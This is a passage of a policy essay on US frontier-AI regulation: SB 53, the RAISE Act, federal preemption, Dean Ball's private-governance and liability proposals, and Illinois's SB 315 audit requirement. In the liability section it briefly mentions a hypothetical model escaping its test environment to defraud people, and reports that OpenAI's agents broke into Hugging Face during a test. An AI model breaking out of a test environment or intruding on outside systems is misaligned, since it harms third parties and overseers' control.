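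Thierer put less weight on disclosure. When the White House framework appeared in March 2026, he called it "a sensible basis for AI governance" in the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. He again singled out rules on frontier labs as the ones Congress should displace, but he did not ask for the disclosure requirements he had allowed for in September. He did not support preemption unconditionally, though. In June 2026, in *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills is a Bad Deal*, he and his R Street colleague Josh Withrow rejected a reported deal in which technology companies would support several online safety bills in return for preemption.

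Chilson's position on a federal disclosure duty is harder to determine. On January 28, 2026, he, Thierer and Kolas signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which asked Congress to suspend certain state AI laws while it worked out a national framework. The letter said this would not leave AI unregulated, since existing laws would still apply, but it did not say what the framework should contain. On April 8, Chilson's *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (2026) defended the White House plan: "The point of preemption isn't immunity, it is consistency". He feared that new state laws would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and that the most restrictive state could set the rule for everyone. Neither concern rules out a uniform duty to publish a safety framework, and in September 2025 he had said SB 53 could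 be fixed without giving up its transparency goals. But he did not ask Congress for such a duty.

Frazier was equally unspecific. He ended his June 2025 critique of RAISE by urging a more centralized approach, and in a late 2025 article he and Thierer demanded a national standard without saying whether it should require disclosure. Of the four, only Ball made a disclosure mandate a condition of preemption.

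Under Ball's terms, the public would keep learning about frontier risks after states lost the power to require disclosure. The moratorium that Frazier and Thierer defended could have eliminated SB 53 without creating a federal duty to replace it. They objected to who made the law, but acting on that objection would have ended the disclosure too, at least until Congress passed something better.

The Senate draft of September 2026 would have given these analysts the single national rule they had asked for, but with the features they had disliked most in SB 1047, a duty of care and a power to block models. A federal law answers Thierer's points about spillover and classified knowledge, but an analyst who thinks "reasonable care" is too vague to obey would have the same objection to a federal statute that used those words.

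The Cato Institute took a middle position that autumn. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a review of Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, Londono (2026) wrote that a federal law could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it displaced the state laws. After the November midterm elections, Londono (2026) observed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed regulation but would have to get it past a president who preferred a light touch. Londono saw room for a modest federal law between the two. If Congress and the president fail to agree, the state laws will stay in force, because a veto can stop a strict federal bill but cannot repeal SB 53 or RAISE.

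## Audits, liability and what safety advocates wanted beyond disclosure

Safety advocates supported SB 53 but said it did too little. In September 2025, while the bill awaited Newsom's signature, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Senator Wiener gave the political reason on the podcast *Scaling Laws* three weeks after the signing (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). SB 1047 would have exposed developers to liability if they skipped safety testing and something bad happened. "That didn't fly", he said, so SB 53 mostly requires them to be open about what they do.

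Wiener's hosts asked whether a company could comply by announcing that it had no safety policy. He confirmed that it could, but he expected few if any companies to try, because the public would react badly. He predicted "pretty good compliance", though he conceded that laws are a little harder to enforce when private parties can't sue.

### The gaps in SB 53

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) listed the act's gaps in a November 2025 paper, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI called SB 53 "a good first step for transparency" but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework".

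ARI's first complaint was that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so ARI expected enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. Its second complaint was that the act sets no minimum, so a company may promise almost nothing or drop an earlier promise.

ARI also wrote that companies have no duty to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk they find in a model already in use. This is slightly too strong, since a large developer would have to act if its own framework promised to. ARI wanted federal experts to have the power to step in during an emergency, but the act gives no official that power.

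The last complaint, about updating, applies only to a federal version. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise SB 53 fairly easily, whereas Congress can take years to amend a law even when members agree on the change. ARI therefore wanted a federal agency to be able to adjust who is covered and what they must report. An advocate could back SB 53 in Sacramento and oppose the same text in Washington because the California law allowed stronger laws to follow, while a federal copy that overrode state law might have prevented them for years.

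Some officials agreed that disclosure was not enough. ARI quoted the report of Newsom's working group, which said "Transparency alone is insufficient" and cited the tobacco industry as one that had distorted the public's understanding of the evidence. ARI also quoted Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of RAISE, argued on economic grounds for a minimum standard in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. If one company tests a model for six months and its rival tests for three, the rival launches first and takes customers. The first company then cuts its next tests to three months, then two, then one. New York had dealt with a similar problem in data security by requiring reasonable protection and letting the attorney general sue, and Bores pointed out that Wall Street had not left.

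Publishing the length of each company's tests would slow this race only if customers cared. Many would not, because the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus are mostly people who never bought anything from the developer. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and market liberals generally accept it as a possible reason for the law to intervene. They disagree with Bores about what form the intervention should take.

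### Verification, minimum standards and liability

Advocates often ask for three further things together, but a law can contain any one of them without the others:

- **Verification** is a check by someone other than the developer on whether its statements are true and whether it keeps its promises. A third-party audit is the usual form.
- **A minimum standard** is a level of safety that every covered developer must reach, whatever it has promised.
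- **Liability** here means tort liability, the duty to compensate people whom one has wrongfully injured. It applies after the harm, and usually the victim brings the case.

Verification is the easiest of these for market liberals to accept. They favor enforcing promises and punishing fraud, and an auditor who checks a company against its own framework does not tell it how to build a model. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's audit law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge what the companies are worth. A market liberal might still object that the state should not force anyone to buy an audit, and that customers or insurers will demand one if it is useful. By contrast, an article in Fortune (2026) supporting a federal verification bill argues that mandatory verification would make an insurance market possible, because insurers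 find catastrophic AI risk hard to cover without a trusted outside assessment.

Liability has deep roots in the same tradition. It doesn't require a regulator, and judges can adapt it to harms as they occur instead of trying to predict them. But its supporters can disagree about who caused a harm. R Street's 2024 letter placed the blame on the person who misuses a model, while SB 1047 would also have held a careless developer responsible.

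A minimum standard is harder to accept, at least if officials write it. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) defend voluntary standards that companies and other interested parties agree on in an open process, as a "second-best" approach when ideal governance is unattainable. But companies can ignore voluntary standards, and the ones Bores worried about would have the most to gain from doing so.

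### Ball's objection to liability for misuse

Ball (2025) set out the most developed market-liberal alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, published five months before SB 53 became law. Ball argued that free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of new technology, but that tort law is a poor way to do it.

He did not want to abolish developers' liability. He thought a developer "could and likely should" have to pay if its model escaped from its test environment and began defrauding people. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, a case close to the one he had imagined.

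Ball opposed making developers liable for their customers' crimes, which he took to be the purpose of SB 1047's liability rules. The victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody sues a power company because a criminal used electricity. He imagined a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts selling it. If the seller were liable for everything people did with intelligence from then on, nobody would stay in business for long.

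Ball also had practical objections, including that victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example was Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that used models made by Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone deployed it and caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims, who receive roughly half the money awarded, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. Ball also repeated his 2024 warning about leaving courts to set the first safety standards.

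The phone company is a better comparison for SB 1047 than the spring. The spring's seller pays for every harm, while the bill's final text required only reasonable care. But a phone company can do little about fraud without listening to calls, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and monitor its own servers for abuse. Ball himself listed both among the safeguards for which only a developer could take primary responsibility.

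Ball also rejected the view that the state should deal only with the person who misuses a model. Under that approach, if AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the developer might have no obligations. He called it "fundamentally unjust" to put the whole burden on law enforcement and taxpayers. On this point he was closer to the sponsors of SB 1047 than to R Street.

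### Private regulators in exchange for protection

Ball proposed giving developers legal protection in exchange for safety work. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would write its own technical standards. Developers could choose which body to join, or join none. A developer that joined would undergo a yearly audit, and nobody could sue it in tort over a customer's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

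The danger is that every company would pick the most lenient regulator. Ball's remedy was to make companies share the consequences of one another's failures. If companies A and B both choose a lax regulator and B's models cause a major disaster, the commission can revoke the regulator's license. A would then lose its protection too, which gives it a reason to avoid lax regulators.

Ball's plan partly resembles SB 1047, whose final text also had a standard of care and yearly audits. But under his plan, private bodies would write the standard, and each developer would decide whether to accept it.

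The plan works only if developers fear lawsuits. Suppose certification costs a company $3 million a year, and the company faces a 1% yearly chance of losing a $500 million misuse case. Its expected loss is $5 million a year, so it should join. If courts rarely hold software makers liable and the real chance is 0.2%, the expected loss is $1 million, and a company that cares only about money should stay out. An article in The Dispatch makes this objection and concludes that reforming liability would defeat the purpose. It adds that governments would have less reason to understand the technology themselves. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht shares Ball's general vision but sees limits to the proposal if AI becomes transformative or national security takes over its development.

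Safety advocates have a different reason to hesitate, because the trade would take away a right to sue that victims may already have. Ball offered a narrower variant in which developers would get full protection only for harms below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the protection could weaken, or disappear and leave developers fully liable. SB 1047 used the same figure for damage from cyberattacks and autonomous crimes.

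Kevin Frazier proposed something looser in The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025). He thought companies experimenting with their own rules learn faster than states do, and that users can reward the companies whose rules work. States could add regulatory sandboxes, in which a company faces lighter consequences for certain harms and gives the government more information in return. Frazier admitted that his argument depends on a healthy market and that some companies would keep their experiments secret. His argument is also harder to apply to catastrophic risks, because bystanders who never used a company's product can't put pressure on it by leaving, as users can.

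### How audits left California and returned in Illinois

Around the end of August 2025, legislators removed SB 53's audit requirement, which was due to start in 2030. Transformer pointed out that the remaining disclosure duties might still strengthen later lawsuits, because published safety policies help a court decide what counts as reasonable care.

Work on auditing continued outside the legislature. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched an auditing institute called AVERI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described how outsiders could assess the leading companies. Its co-authors included Ball, many safety researchers and Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who has proposed using tort law against catastrophic AI risk. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the paper defined four levels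 of assurance and argued that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to information companies don't publish. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Brundage also argued that audits should focus on the organizations that build AI instead of individual models, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued that regulation should.

Illinois then became the first state to require audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The first parts take effect in January 2027, and the duties to have a framework and an audit begin on January 1, 2028, two years earlier than California had planned.

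The Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies much of SB 53, including the ten topics for a framework and the $500 million revenue threshold. The table compares the law's audits with those in Ball's plan.

| | Ball's plan (April 2025) | Illinois (from 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers that choose to | Every large developer |
| What the auditor checks against | Technical standards written by a private body | The act's rules on frameworks and publication, and the developer's own framework |
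| Who approves the auditor | A government commission | Nobody, but the auditor must be competent and financially independent |
| What the developer gains | Protection from suits over customers' misuse | No legal protection |
| What it risks | Losing that protection | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The company hires and pays its auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result. The auditor may see whatever the work reasonably requires, including unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and explains any material deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

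Even with audits, the Illinois law is still transparency-only. An audit would catch a company that promised a test and skipped it, but not one whose framework was too weak, which was ARI's second complaint. The audit also does not directly cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section, although an auditor could check whether the company followed its own procedures for identifying incidents.

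Illinois also tried to protect the requirement from a weaker federal law. A company may comply with SB 315 by following federal rules, but only if those rules also require independent audits. Congress could still override that clause.

Ball welcomed the Illinois audits shortly before Pritzker signed the bill, and he appears to be the only market-liberal analyst to have published an assessment of them. Most of the public opposition came from trade associations, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

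### Whether there are enough auditors

Frazier had raised the main practical objection a year earlier, when he criticized an audit requirement in a draft of RAISE. He pointed out that few outsiders had the skills to do such audits. He also thought the problem would grow if other states copied the idea. Courts in each state might read similar laws differently, so an auditor who could certify compliance with one might be unable to certify compliance with another, and companies could face one audit after another for different states. He also doubted that audits reliably achieve their purpose, citing allegations that companies exaggerate their environmental records, known as "greenwashing."

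The trade association NetChoice took the scarcity argument further in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026), its testimony against the bill. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Bos said none exist for the safety of frontier models and nobody certifies auditors for that work. She argued that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk a penalty. She asked the legislature to drop the audit requirement, or at least to study first whether anyone could carry out the audits.

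Bos also criticized a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The version she testified on may have included such a ban, but the signed act's section on developers' duties does not, so this objection does not apply to the law.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the usual reply that requiring audits by a set date will create a market for auditors. Few people will train as frontier AI auditors while no company has to hire one. Once AI companies know they must have an audit in 2028, audit firms have a reason to recruit and to agree on methods. The center also considers the task modest, since auditors only have to check compliance, not judge whether a model is safe.

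The reply is fairly convincing while Illinois is the only state that requires audits. If ten companies fall under its law, they will need ten audits a year, which a handful of teams could do. If ten states each required a separate audit, the same companies would need a hundred, and Frazier's worry would be serious. There are also early signs of preparation. MINT Research described a pilot in August 2026 in which outsiders could test a Google model without revealing their test questions to the company, though compliance auditors need more than a method for testing models.

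A more stubborn problem is that auditors may have to check promises too vague to break. The NYU center complained that some companies' frameworks contain promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input". SB 315 could make this worse by giving companies a reason to write vaguely, since an auditor can only find violations of precise promises. The center suggested that the Illinois agency in charge publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, but better audits won't help much if the frameworks stay vague. Fixing that would take a rule about what the frameworks must contain, which might turn into a minimum standard.

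### A first step or a stopping point

By "first step," ARI meant that more should follow. The NYU center also wanted other states to go beyond Illinois and define what an adequate framework contains. Wiener was less definite. When asked about his next AI bill in October 2025, he said, "We don't have any specific plans for 2026." Newsom's November 2026 proposals addressed three of the gaps ARI had listed a year earlier: verification, minimum standards and emergency powers.

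Among the market liberals, R Street and Chilson had opposed SB 53 or bills like it, so they did not see such laws as a first step toward further rules. Reason Foundation hoped that disclosure would help lawmakers write better rules later, but did not say which rules it would accept. Frazier disliked audits imposed by individual states, but he ended his critique of RAISE by calling for "robust, consensus-based technical standards and auditing practices" within a federal system.

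Ball had proposed going beyond disclosure before SB 53 took its final form, but he didn't present private governance as a permanent arrangement. Once society has adjusted to advanced AI, he wrote, the rules might need to be "more expansive or considerably lighter touch". He objected mainly to putting a single government regulator in charge, because he expected doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens to lobby it to hold the technology back. Newsom's proposal for mandatory auditors is therefore easier to reconcile with Ball's position than Newsom's proposal for binding standards, unless competing private bodies write the standards.
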